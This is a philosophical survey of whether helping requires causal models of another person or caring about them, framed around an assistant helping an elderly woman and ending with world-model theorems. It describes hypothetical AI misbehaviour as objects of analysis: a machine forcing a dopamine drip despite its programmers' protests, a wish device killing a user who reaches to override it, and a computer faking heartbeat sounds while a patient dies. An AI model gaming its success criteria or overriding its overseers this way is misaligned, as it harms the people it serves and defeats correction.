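Shaun Gallagher argues that in most everyday encounters, people simply see that someone is upset or about to stand up. He thinks theory and simulation both rest on the false assumption that minds are hidden and have to be worked out from behaviour. At the restaurant, the assistant sees Mrs Okafor lean forward, watch her sister's lips and laugh a moment too late. On this view, he sees directly that she is struggling, rather than noticing these movements first and then inferring it.

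Gallagher accepts that such perception takes learning. He calls it "smart" because past experience shapes what people see. An assistant on his first day might look at the same table and see an old woman enjoying her lunch. The experienced assistant sees more because he has learned how her behaviour varies with the room. If his impression would change in the right way with the circumstances, he has an implicit model, although he isn't aware of using one.

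The assistant may see her strain, but it is harder to see what would relieve it. She might need a quieter table, a new battery for her hearing aid, or just a shorter lunch. On Colton's account of needs, the answer depends on how her life would go with and without each of these, which her face doesn't show. Gallagher could reply that a skilled carer sees the corner table as the place for her, as Dreyfus's teacher sees the window as something to open. This is plausible in a familiar restaurant, but in one that is new to both of them, the assistant has to draw on what he knows about noise.

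### Understanding as something two people do together

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, think that even Gallagher pays too little attention to what goes on between people. They compare the usual picture of social understanding to Hitchcock's film *Rear Window*, whose hero watches his neighbours from his flat and tries to work out what they are up to. Their own account is enactive, meaning it starts from what a living thing does. On this view, an organism finds out what matters to it by acting, rather than by taking in neutral information and deciding afterwards what it means. People discover that a sponge is soft, for example, by squeezing it. In "participatory sense-making", two people make sense of things together in this way, so that what something means to each of them develops as they interact.

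De Jaegher and Di Paolo support this with two experiments on babies. In the first, a mother playing with her baby suddenly goes still and blank-faced, and the baby becomes distressed. Direct perception can explain this, since her face has stopped expressing anything. In the second, mother and baby play over a live video link until the researchers replace the mother's picture with a recording of her from earlier in the session. Her face is as expressive as before, but the baby gets upset. De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that the baby had been responding to the exchange as well as to her expressions.

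Much of their argument depends on coordination, which they define as a non-accidental correlation between the behaviour of two or more systems that influence each other, have done so in the past, or share an influence. Coordination often takes no skill. In one experiment, pairs of people swung pendulums and tried not to synchronise. They succeeded when they couldn't see each other, but tended strongly to synchronise when they could. Coordination can also be loose. When an adult and a child walk together, their natural paces differ, so the adult slows down now and then and the child skips a step or two.

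Suppose that the assistant walks Mrs Okafor to the bus stop. He shortens his stride, she hurries a little, and she gets the slow pace she needs without either of them thinking about it. This is the best case for understanding another person without a causal model. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* calls its version of this view "non-representational", and holds that social understanding arises from moment to moment between two people rather than from one theorising about or simulating the other.

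But two pendulum clocks on the same wall will also fall into step, because each makes the wall vibrate slightly, and nobody would say that either clock understands the other. For De Jaegher and Di Paolo, the difference is that the walk matters to the people on it, whereas the vibrations don't matter to a clock. That difference doesn't show that the assistant has understood what she needs, because he would adjust his stride in the same way for a friend who was dawdling.

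Live adjustment also stops when she isn't there to respond. When the assistant books Sunday's table on Thursday, he has to predict how she will manage in a room she isn't in yet. He may have learned how to do this from their earlier lunches, but then he is using what he learned to make a prediction. If he could also use it to predict how she would manage in a room with a carpet and no music, it works as a causal model.

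In "The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research", Søren Overgaard and John Michael argue more broadly that proponents of the interactive turn have not supported their claim that mainstream research is fundamentally flawed because it neglects interaction. A defender of the theory theory can explain the baby experiments, for example, by saying that the baby has come to expect its mother to respond and notices when she doesn't. The baby would then have learned about interaction, and perhaps through it, but the learning would still have taken place in the baby.

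Enactivists reply that they never meant interaction to explain all of social understanding. In a later article, "Enactivism Is Not Interactionism", the view's two founders insist that their account includes individuals and what they bring to an encounter. The 2007 paper already accepts that working out someone's intentions from observation belongs in a theory of social understanding, and objects only to treating it as the whole theory. This reply makes the view easier to believe but weakens its case against causal models, because what a person brings to an encounter may well include a model.

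### Whether one can know a need without caring

Neither the theory theory nor simulation theory requires a person to be kind in order to understand someone else. Mrs Okafor's nephew, who wants money from her, could use either method, and direct perception would also let him see that she was struggling. Some philosophers find this unsurprising because they think knowing and caring are separate.

David Hume is the classic source for the view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A post for Oxford University Press (2015) explains that, on the Humean view, I should change my beliefs when they don't fit the world, but change the world when it doesn't fit my desires. So the nephew can correctly believe that his aunt needs a quiet place to see her sister, but that belief won't move him to help unless he also wants her to have one. Hume's great opponent on this point is Immanuel Kant, who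 thought that reason alone can move a person to act.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, applies a similar separation to every possible mind. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Decision theory shows why this seems possible. A standard way to score an action is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and add up the results:

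score of an action = sum of P(outcome if one takes the action) × U(outcome)

The probabilities *P* come from a model of the world, but the values *U* do not. Suppose Mrs Okafor's friend and her nephew share a model in which the sisters have a 90% chance of a good talk at the sister's flat and a 20% chance at the restaurant. The friend wants them to have a good talk, so she suggests the flat. The nephew wants a loan, and he knows his aunt agrees to one 60% of the time when she is in a good mood and 10% when she isn't.

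chance of a loan after lunch at the flat = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55
chance of a loan after lunch at the restaurant = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

So he suggests the flat too, and nobody could tell from this choice which of them cares about her. Then both learn that when she feels lonely after spending Sunday alone, she lends money 70% of the time. The nephew now does best by getting the lunch cancelled, while the friend has one more reason to make sure it goes ahead.

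Bostrom's argument draws support from Hume but does not depend on him. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, he says, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire such beliefs, or it might be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. *Superintelligence 9* calls the possibility of never acquiring such beliefs interesting, because one might expect an agent that is good at getting what it wants to have mostly true beliefs. For Bostrom's purposes, however, the agent needs only the beliefs that help it get what it wants.

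Bostrom's thesis concerns intelligence only in the sense of skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He says that Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, might be irrational and still be highly intelligent. He also allows that there might be moral facts which nobody can fully comprehend without being moved by them, in which case an intelligent agent could lack whatever it takes to comprehend them. So his thesis implies only that indifferent people could be formidable planners, which is compatible with the view that they miss something about what others need.

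### The genie that knows what you meant

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that in a really intelligent machine knowledge and motivation could not come apart so badly. His title refers to a story about a superintelligent machine whose instruction is to maximise human pleasure, and which therefore puts everyone on a drip of the brain chemical dopamine, whether they like it or not. Loosemore thinks the story contradicts itself. His argument goes like this:

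1. A superintelligent machine would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, since its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be mistaken and it has to cut its searches short.
2. When its programmers protest that they never meant this, it has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusion as beyond doubt.
4. It cannot coherently do that and also know that it is fallible.

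Loosemore calls the assumption in the third step the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He blames it on designs in which the machine stores its goals as explicit statements and works out how to satisfy them. He prefers systems in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. Such a system's values would be spread across it and sensitive to context, so no single badly worded goal could lead it astray. He says that people, of whom there are about seven billion, are systems of this kind. He predicts that a machine of the first kind would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as one of the second.

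Rob Bensinger and other writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, reply that the machine in the story need not have made a factual mistake. It may predict that everyone will object to the drip, and know that its programmers would have written a different goal if they had foreseen the result. But its goal is to maximise pleasure as the code defines it, and neither fact changes that. The reply has become a slogan, "the genie knows but doesn't care", which *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* quotes. The programmers also can't just wait until the machine is clever enough to work out what they meant, because becoming cleverer won't give it a reason to act on the answer unless its first goal already does.

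Loosemore has shown that a sensible machine would doubt its conclusions, but not that it would doubt its goals. His second step takes the programmers' protest as evidence of an error. It is evidence only if the machine treats its stated goal as an attempt, possibly a flawed one, to express something else. A machine that takes the stated goal as the final standard can doubt its own reasoning and still install the drip.

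His point about design still holds. The story assumes a machine that keeps its knowledge separate from a short statement of its goals, but not every machine has to be built that way. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that current AI systems learn from a huge amount of human writing at the start of their training, so they have to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty early. It accepts that a system could grasp these concepts without being motivated by them, but suggests that learning them so early may still make a difference.

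The same question comes up about what the pessimists originally predicted. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, describes an imaginary device that grants wishes by resetting time until it gets an outcome that fits the wish. The device has a regret button and strongly avoids futures in which the user presses it. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* includes a summary of the later dispute. One side says that Yudkowsky made common sense sound very hard for a machine, but language models turned out to have a good deal of it and mostly do what people intend. Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares answer that the difficulty was always getting a machine to care.

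Understanding even an everyday request takes more than the words. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* notes that people never fully specify what they want, and that a competent person either knows enough of the context or asks. Someone who brings you hot coffee when you wanted it iced has misunderstood you. Mrs Okafor's nephew is a harder case for anyone who thinks that understanding requires care, because he has not misunderstood her.

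### Attention, virtue and care

Iris Murdoch gives an example of how caring might improve what a person knows. In "The Idea of Perfection", a mother-in-law, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, noisy and tiresomely juvenile. M always behaves beautifully to D, so D never suspects her opinion. Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died, so that nothing M does can affect her. Then M reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and delightfully youthful rather than juvenile.

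Murdoch thinks that M has done something morally important even though her behaviour hasn't changed. M has attended to D justly and lovingly, which lets her see D as she really is. On this view, the main obstacle to knowing other people is the self, including our jealousy and our wish to be comfortable. An assistant who finds Mrs Okafor's cancellations irritating may decide she is being difficult, and may need to recognise his irritation before he can notice her trouble hearing.

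The example does not prove that a loving look is always more accurate. M might be deceiving herself out of kindness, as Murdoch admits some people would say. Murdoch avoids this problem by choosing a case in which D really is as M comes to see her. M also gets no new information about D, so a Humean could say that only her attitude has changed. "Juvenile" and "youthful" may describe the same behaviour with disapproval and approval. Murdoch would deny that the description and the approval can be separated so neatly.

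John McDowell defends that denial in "Virtue and Reason" (1979). He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to a certain kind of requirement that situations impose on us. A kind person sees that Mrs Okafor's difficulty calls for something, and McDowell counts this as knowledge. Nobody can write this knowledge down as a set of rules, because following even carefully written rules mechanically would be clearly wrong in some cases. A kind person also doesn't weigh Mrs Okafor's difficulty against, say, the chance of leaving work early. Once she sees what the situation requires, leaving early no longer counts as a reason at all.

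McDowell concludes that nobody can see a situation exactly as the kind person does and find no reason to act, and that people who aren't moved have at best a clouded view of it. A Humean will object that this is true by definition, since anyone who fails to act counts as not having seen the situation properly. McDowell makes a more testable claim in a related paper, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". An outsider with no grasp of what kind people are concerned about could memorise every act they had ever called kind and still not know which new acts they would call kind, because the acts may have nothing in common apart from that concern. The outsider would have to understand the concern, but McDowell does not say that he would have to share it.

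Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), describes more fully what happens in the person who cares. The first part is engrossment, in which the carer receives what the other person feels. She does not ask how she would feel in their place, which Noddings thinks would be projecting herself onto them. The second part is motivational displacement, in which the carer's energy goes into the other person's projects instead of her own. Caring is complete only when the other person recognises it in some way. Noddings accepts that a carer often has to stop and calculate to solve a practical problem, but she worries that the carer will go on solving the problem and forget the person who has it, as the assistant would if he became absorbed in comparing the acoustics of restaurants.

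Noddings's account separates engrossment from motivational displacement, so someone can have the first without the second. A good interrogator, for example, can be intensely receptive to a person for an hour without being moved to help them. Noddings would not call this caring, but the interrogator might well come to know what the person thinks and feels.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik also treats care as a form of intelligence. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, she contrasts it with a social contract, in which independent people trade off their interests. A father caring for a helpless baby extends his own interests to include the baby's, which Gopnik calls a challenging cognitive task. Care also involves letting the other person form their own goals, which teachers and therapists find hard to balance with giving guidance. On this view, a carer has to know more than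 how to achieve a fixed result, because the person being cared for may change what the result should be.

The mathematician David Spivak says in *Who cares about a computation?* (2026) that to care about something is to see a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and to try to stay faithful to that possibility beyond any particular model, measurement or goal. The carer tries to learn the thing's actual condition and corrects herself in light of what she finds. Spivak calls this being answerable to the thing.

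Spivak imagines putting a computer in charge of a patient and telling it that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer could meet that condition by installing a device that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Anyone who cared about the patient and heard about this would run to see how the patient was. Spivak argues that no definition of success, including the carer's own, covers everything the carer is answerable to.

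The computer in this example may not lack causal knowledge. It must know what the detector responds to in order to choose the sound device, and it might also know that the patient is dying. A programmer could add a second condition, such as a normal level of oxygen in the blood, but the computer might find a way to fake that too. It has no tendency to treat the instruction as a fallible guide to what is good for the patient. Loosemore assumed that a sensible machine would have this tendency. Spivak thinks that present-day computers don't have it and that nobody has a theory of how to give it to them.

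Spivak doesn't think it is impossible, though. He imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on, and says that in principle all of this could be done by computation. But tracking the servers' health would not be enough. Their decline would have to bother the AI, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way for it to stop being bothered, easier than turning off the alarm. Spivak says he doesn't know how to specify this.

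Spivak also insists that caring is different from being good. He writes that Hitler cared about a Germany without Jews, but Jews were not what was holding Germany back, so nothing Hitler did to them could have brought about the flourishing country he wanted. For Spivak, care based on a false understanding of its object fails by its own standard. He therefore doesn't think care guarantees knowledge, since a carer can be devoted and persistent but misunderstand the problem.

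### What the skilled manipulator misses

Mrs Okafor's nephew is a good test for all of these views because he seems to see her needs clearly and uses them to get money. He knows that she can't hear in the restaurant, that she misses her sister and that she is ashamed to say so. He had a reason to look, so he may have noticed these things before anyone else did.

Murdoch's defenders can say that the nephew's attention is selective. He studies whatever affects his aunt's willingness to lend and ignores the rest, so he may never notice that she has started skipping meals. But this gap in his knowledge comes from what he happens to want. A manipulator who planned to live off his aunt for twenty years would have good reason to watch what she ate. And if selfishness distorts what people see, it doesn't distort everything equally, so the nephew may flatter himself about his own character and still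 judge his aunt's quite accurately.

McDowell would say that the nephew knows the facts but doesn't see them as calling for anything from him, though he may see them as an opportunity. Whether this is a failure of knowledge or of will depends on whether seeing that Mrs Okafor's loneliness is a reason to help her is part of knowing what her situation is like. McDowell thinks it is. A Humean would call it a response to the situation, and would ask for one question about her life that the nephew would get wrong because he doesn't care. If there is no such question, the only thing he fails to know is that he ought to help, and he might say that he knows this too but doesn't feel like helping.

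Noddings and Spivak have a better reply, because it concerns what happens over time. Once the nephew has his loan, he has no further reason to pay attention to his aunt. If her hearing gets worse in the winter, he won't find out, and by spring his understanding of her will be out of date. He may also lose his best source of information, Mrs Okafor herself, who tells the friend things she would never tell a nephew whose motives she suspected. On this reply, his failure of will comes first and causes his failure of knowledge.

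The reply is a prediction about how well indifferent people keep up with someone whose needs change, so it doesn't show that the nephew misunderstands her today. A patient manipulator with a long-term interest could also be an exception. Studies of psychopathy and brain lesions provide evidence about how separable accurate understanding and concern are in people. The nephew seems possible in principle, and if he is, a person can know what someone needs at a given moment without caring about it.

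Someone can also care a great deal about another person without knowing what they need. Mrs Okafor's sister loves her and wants nothing from her, but may keep choosing the same loud restaurant every month because the two of them have always been happy there, and take each cancellation as a sign that she should try harder to get Mrs Okafor to come.

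## Theorems on whether a capable agent must contain a model of its world

When the restaurant moves the kitchen door, Mrs Okafor's friend changes tables straight away, which suggests that she has an implicit model of noise and hearing, though a single good choice could be luck. Several researchers have tried to prove that any agent which acts well in enough different situations must carry information about how its world works, however it learned to act. If they are right, whether a helper needs a causal model depends on the range of situations it has to handle well.

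### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who studied control and feedback, published a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C.

Their proof shows less than the title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it applies only to good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. It also defines "model" so loosely that a regulator can qualify by responding the same way to every state of the system. If Mrs Okafor's flat is well insulated, a heater stuck on one setting may keep it at 21 °C all winter. The heater would then count as a model of the flat, although nobody could use it to learn what would happen if she opened a window.

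Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement that applies more widely. Whenever an agent keeps things within the desired range, an observer can consistently treat it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as its sensors respond. But the beliefs may be trivial. An observer could credit the stuck heater with an unchanging belief that the room is somewhere in the right range. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. Having beliefs in this sense is close to having a model in the generous sense that Jaeger and colleagues apply to a bacterium. The result doesn't show that a helper has to know much about the person being helped.

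### Coping with changed circumstances

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a more demanding theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They consider an agent that has to keep making good decisions when its circumstances change, and they measure its performance by its regret, which is the difference between the average result of the best possible policy and the agent's average result. If the best policy would give Mrs Okafor a good afternoon 80% of the time and the assistant manages 75%, his regret is 5 percentage points.

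A distribution shift is a change that alters how likely things are, such as a restaurant putting in a carpet. Richens and Everitt treat shifts as interventions in Pearl's sense. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a large enough set of shifts, one can work out an approximate causal model from its decisions alone. The model covers everything that influences how well the decisions turn out, including things the agent never observes. The model is exact when regret is zero, and its error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small.

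The method is to vary the circumstances gradually and find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose on Sunday mornings the assistant books Mrs Okafor's taxi home for either two o'clock or four o'clock. Four is right if she can follow her sister's talk and two if she can't, and the mistakes are equally bad. So he should book the four o'clock taxi whenever her chance of following the talk is above 50%.

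First, a tester tells him that the lunch will be in a loud room with probability *r*, and that otherwise her sister will write everything down, so that Mrs Okafor is certain to follow. As the tester raises *r*, the assistant switches to the early taxi at 0.625. At that point her overall chance of following must be 50%, which reveals her chance in a loud room:

0.625 × P(follows in a loud room) + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5
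P(follows in a loud room) = 0.2

Next, the tester mixes loud rooms with quiet ones, and the assistant switches when the probability of a loud room reaches about 0.571:

0.571 × 0.2 + 0.429 × P(follows in a quiet room) = 0.5
P(follows in a quiet room) ≈ 0.9

The assistant has only chosen between two taxis, but the tester now knows that quiet rooms help Mrs Okafor hear, and by how much. If the assistant had been wrong about either probability, he would have switched at the wrong point and sometimes booked the wrong taxi.

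Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. She can't experiment on them to find out what has changed. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. When Mrs Okafor starts taking a new medicine, her assistant is in a similar position.

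However, the proof assumes an agent that does well under interventions on every relevant variable and under random mixtures of them, and no human carer has faced such a test. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have part of the causal model. This is plausible, but they do not prove it. They also assume the agent is told which shift has occurred. This strengthens their conclusion, since an agent that had to discover the shift for itself would need at least as much knowledge. The theorem holds for "almost all" decision problems and excludes those in which the agent's decision changes the circumstances that determine the result. Booking a taxi is covered because it does not affect Mrs Okafor's hearing. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do change the environment.

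### Pursuing many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent has to know to pursue many different goals in surroundings that stay the same. Their environment has a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. In each state it chooses an action, and the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* never changes. The full set of these probabilities is a world model.

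The agent receives a goal and chooses each action based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charging station. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault, so it should consider which it is more likely to manage.

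The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, *d*, limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − *d*) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds

If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with *d* = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. This must hold for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

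The goals in the proof are bets about how often something will happen. As an example, we can treat Mrs Okafor as part of the environment, though this goes beyond anything Richens and colleagues prove. Suppose she agrees 70% of the time when the assistant suggests the quiet table, and he will suggest it ten times. A tester gives him the goal of either writing "few" in his notebook and having her agree at most *r* times, or writing "many" and having her agree more than *r* times. He can't influence her answers, so his best strategy is to choose the more likely alternative before he starts.

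*r* = 6: at most 6 has probability 0.35, more than 6 has probability 0.65
*r* = 7: at most 7 has probability 0.62, more than 7 has probability 0.38

An assistant who always chooses well writes "many" when *r* is 6 and "few" when it is 7. The tester can infer from this switch alone that the probability that she agrees is between about 0.64 and 0.74. With more trials, the range gets narrower. An imperfect assistant may switch a little early or late, but he can't choose the worse alternative when the difference is large. If *d* is 0.1, his choice is uninformative only when the better alternative has less than about a 53% chance.

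By asking such questions about every state, action and outcome, the tester can recover the whole world model. If *P* is the true probability of an outcome, the theorem limits the error in the estimate:

error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)))

For *P* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, the limits are:

*n* = 51: √(0.5 / 45) ≈ 0.105
*n* = 201: √(0.5 / 180) ≈ 0.053

So an agent that can handle goals about four times as deep must carry information that is about twice as precise. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (*d* = 0.9) must know each such probability to within 0.1 if it achieves that rate for goals of depth 501.

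The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their probability. If something happens 1% of the time, the permitted error at *n* = 51 and *d* = 0.1 is about 2 percentage points, twice the probability. An assistant could meet the theorem's standard without knowing whether a certain food makes Mrs Okafor choke once in a hundred meals or never.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on a simulated agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to it. They still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

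### Helping only with the need of the moment

The bound is not useful for goals of depth 1, and Richens and colleagues explain why in their second theorem. If an agent's goals all have to come true immediately after its first action, the agent can always act optimally without its choices revealing any of the probabilities, even roughly.

The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If Mrs Okafor is thirsty, the assistant should bring her water, not a biscuit. He would make the same choice whether water relieved her thirst 90% or 40% of the time, as long as a biscuit did worse. His choice may show which response works best, but not how well any of them works or what happens afterwards.

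So a helper who only answers the need of the moment can do well with a set of habits, like the waiter who seats every older customer in the quiet corner. This is the best support the theorems give to the idea of helping without a model. A real helper of this kind may still have a model, but good results in the moment are not enough to prove that she does.

But many needs last longer than a moment. According to Colton, whether Mrs Okafor needs something depends on how her life goes from now on, so a helper who never looks beyond the next step can't reliably meet such needs. Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to single decisions, so even a helper who makes only one-off decisions may need a causal model if circumstances keep changing. The waiter's habit, for example, would fail if the kitchen door were moved.

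### How much causal knowledge the theorems require

An agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with changed circumstances than to pursue many goals in the same circumstances. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two variables that change together. Suppose Mrs Okafor is more tired in the weeks when she hears badly. A world model can predict next week's tiredness and hearing from this week's without specifying whether straining to hear tires her or tiredness makes it harder to listen. An assistant could plan well with this model as long as nothing else changed. But to predict whether a better hearing aid would make her less tired, he would need to know whether straining to hear tires her.

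Neither theorem covers Pearl's third level, which concerns what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that even exact knowledge of what each action tends to do does not generally settle such questions. Suppose Mrs Okafor arrives at lunch in good spirits half the time, whether she takes the bus or a taxi. Perhaps her mood depends only on how she slept. Or perhaps only the bus suits her on half of all days, and only the taxi on the other half. Last Sunday she took the bus and arrived upset. Under the first explanation, she would have been upset in a taxi too, but under the second, she would have arrived in good spirits. Both explanations give the same 50% for each action, so an assistant could plan her journeys as well as anyone and still not know whether a taxi would have helped last Sunday.

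### Containing a model and computing over it

These theorems show that a tester can extract a model from a capable agent's choices, but not that the agent uses a model to make them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the first theorem leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally and, if so, how. Richens and colleagues say the same about theirs.

Imagine that the care agency gives a new assistant a book that lists what to do for every possible history of Mrs Okafor's lunches and every goal he might receive. He looks up the right line and follows it. If the book is good enough, the tester can question him as before and find out how likely Mrs Okafor is to accept the quiet table, even though he may never have thought about noise. The information is in the book, and the tester does all the calculating.

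In these theorems, an agent contains a model if its policy contains enough information to reconstruct one. An agent calculates with a model when it works out what would follow from different actions and chooses accordingly. The theorems support the claim that a capable agent has an implicit model, but they don't establish whether it calculates with that model, so they are compatible with much of what Dreyfus says about skilled coping.

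A real agent probably could not work like the book. The number of possible goals grows so fast with their depth that the book would soon be too large to store, so a brain or a computer program must store something more compact and work out its responses from that. This is a good reason to suspect that capable agents do some computing, but it follows from the limits of storage, not from the theorems. What the agent stores also need not look like a causal diagram or a series of predictions. To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it, for instance by altering an internal state that seems to represent the world and checking whether the agent then acts as if the world had changed.

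*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracted world models from agents that had learned only how much future reward to expect from each action, which is roughly the kind of learning that Dreyfus suggested adding to Freeman's account of the rabbit. One agent controlled a simulated robot arm and trained on four goals. Its estimates of future reward were only roughly right, with an error of 0.57 on a scale where 0 is perfect. But the expected rewards for different goals are related through what each action does to the arm, and the paper used these relations to extract a world model with an error of only 0.00012. This weakens the case that Dreyfus's rabbit could do without a model, since learning from reward may give the animal a model that it never consults. However, the extracted model describes the agent's training environment, so it doesn't show that the agent would cope if that environment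 changed.

### What the agent cannot see and has to remember

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything that matters, but the assistant can't see whether Mrs Okafor is following the conversation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to agents that see only part of the state and act partly at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between two alternatives would always get at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

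The extension works only if the goals refer to the hidden states. Suppose the assistant has to bet on whether Mrs Okafor will follow the conversation at more than seven of the next ten lunches. To bet well, he has to know how likely she is to follow it, even if he never finds out whether he won. If the bet is about how often she smiles, he only has to know how likely she is to smile. Cifuentes points out that an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world when its goals refer only to what it observes.

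This matters for needs because, as McLeod argues, people learn of them only from signs. If an agency rates its assistants by how often clients smile and say thank you, a high rating doesn't show that the assistants know whether the clients can hear, since Mrs Okafor may smile because she has missed what her sister said.

When an agent can't see everything, it has to remember some of what it has seen. Nayebi proves that an agent that does well on average can't treat two histories as the same if they call for opposite and confident bets. Suppose Mrs Okafor says "I'm fine" on two different Fridays. Before the first, she had a new battery fitted in her hearing aid, and there is a 90% chance that she will go to lunch. Before the second, she had argued with her sister, and the chance is 10%. If the assistant remembers only her last words, he has to bet the same way both times. Whichever way he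 bets, he will be right 50% of the time on average, when he could have been right 90%. His average regret, as a share of the best possible result, is 1 − 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.44.

A simple bet of this kind doesn't show how likely the agent thinks an outcome is. Someone who bets that Mrs Okafor will go to lunch may think the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi shows that the tester can recover the actual probabilities by asking the agent to choose between its bet and lotteries with various known chances of winning. He also stresses that an agent doesn't need to draw distinctions that none of its goals depend on. If nobody tests the assistant on whether Mrs Okafor is lonely, his good record doesn't show that he would know.

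Yamin, Deka and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) about agents that move between environments without knowing which one they are in. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, a nearly optimal agent's memory has to distinguish them. It doesn't have to if one action suits both. If Mrs Okafor is quiet because she is either tired or struggling to hear, a short lunch at home may be right in either case, and the assistant can help her without knowing which it is. But he has to know which it is to choose between a nap and a new hearing aid.

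An agent can distinguish two environments without having a model of them. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can approximately reconstruct from the agent's memory what each action would do next, but only if the memory also holds enough information to estimate the value of actions for a suitable range of further goals.

### When the environment is another person

The 2025 theorem's assumptions fit Mrs Okafor's case badly. Her hearing is getting worse, so the probabilities change. She may agree to the quiet table the first time because it is new and refuse the tenth time because she is sick of the suggestion. The proof also requires the agent to be able to return to the same state repeatedly, but if the sisters fall out for good, no action will bring back the Sundays they used to have. The theorem therefore doesn't prove anything about carers, though it may still be a useful guide to what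 a good carer must know.

None of these theorems proves that a capable agent must model other agents as having minds. Richens and colleagues work with a single agent in its environment. If that environment included a person, their world model would give the probability of each thing she might do, but it need not represent what she believes or wants. Richens and Everitt's theorem comes closer, because it covers hidden causes. If Mrs Okafor's belief that her sister is angry affects how lunch goes, and the assistant has to do well however that belief changes, their argument suggests that he must carry information about it. But this treats her belief as just another variable, like the noise in the room, and Richens and Everitt do not apply their result to minds in this way.

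*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as an open question when an agent needs theory of mind, including whether it is necessary only when game theory can't supply an answer. The paper's own causal account is limited to conflicts. In an evolutionary model by Tom Lenaerts and colleagues (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), strategies that use theory of mind spread through a population when the agents have limited rationality and are uncertain about larger future gains. This shows that modelling others can be advantageous under those conditions, but not that every successful agent has to do it.

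All the theorems also assume that the agent's goal is known. The tester can learn what the assistant knows about Mrs Okafor because the tester has told him what to aim for. Richens and colleagues compare their method, which works out the model from the goal and the behaviour, with two other problems. In planning, an agent uses a model and a goal to work out what to do. In inverse planning, an observer uses a model and someone's behaviour to work out the goal. An assistant who watches Mrs Okafor cancel another lunch has only her behaviour, and he can't work out from it both what she is aiming for and what she believes about the world without further assumptions.

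## Algorithms that infer what a person wants, and algorithms that help without inferring it

Mrs Okafor cancels restaurant lunches but welcomes her sister at home, and her assistant has to decide how to respond. Computer scientists have designed algorithms for helpers in his position. Some infer what a person wants from what she does, while others try to increase what she is able to do without guessing her aims.

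### Inverse planning

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe inverse planning as interpreting actions through the goals and constraints that could explain them. The calculation applies Bayes' rule to goals:

P(goal | actions) is proportional to P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

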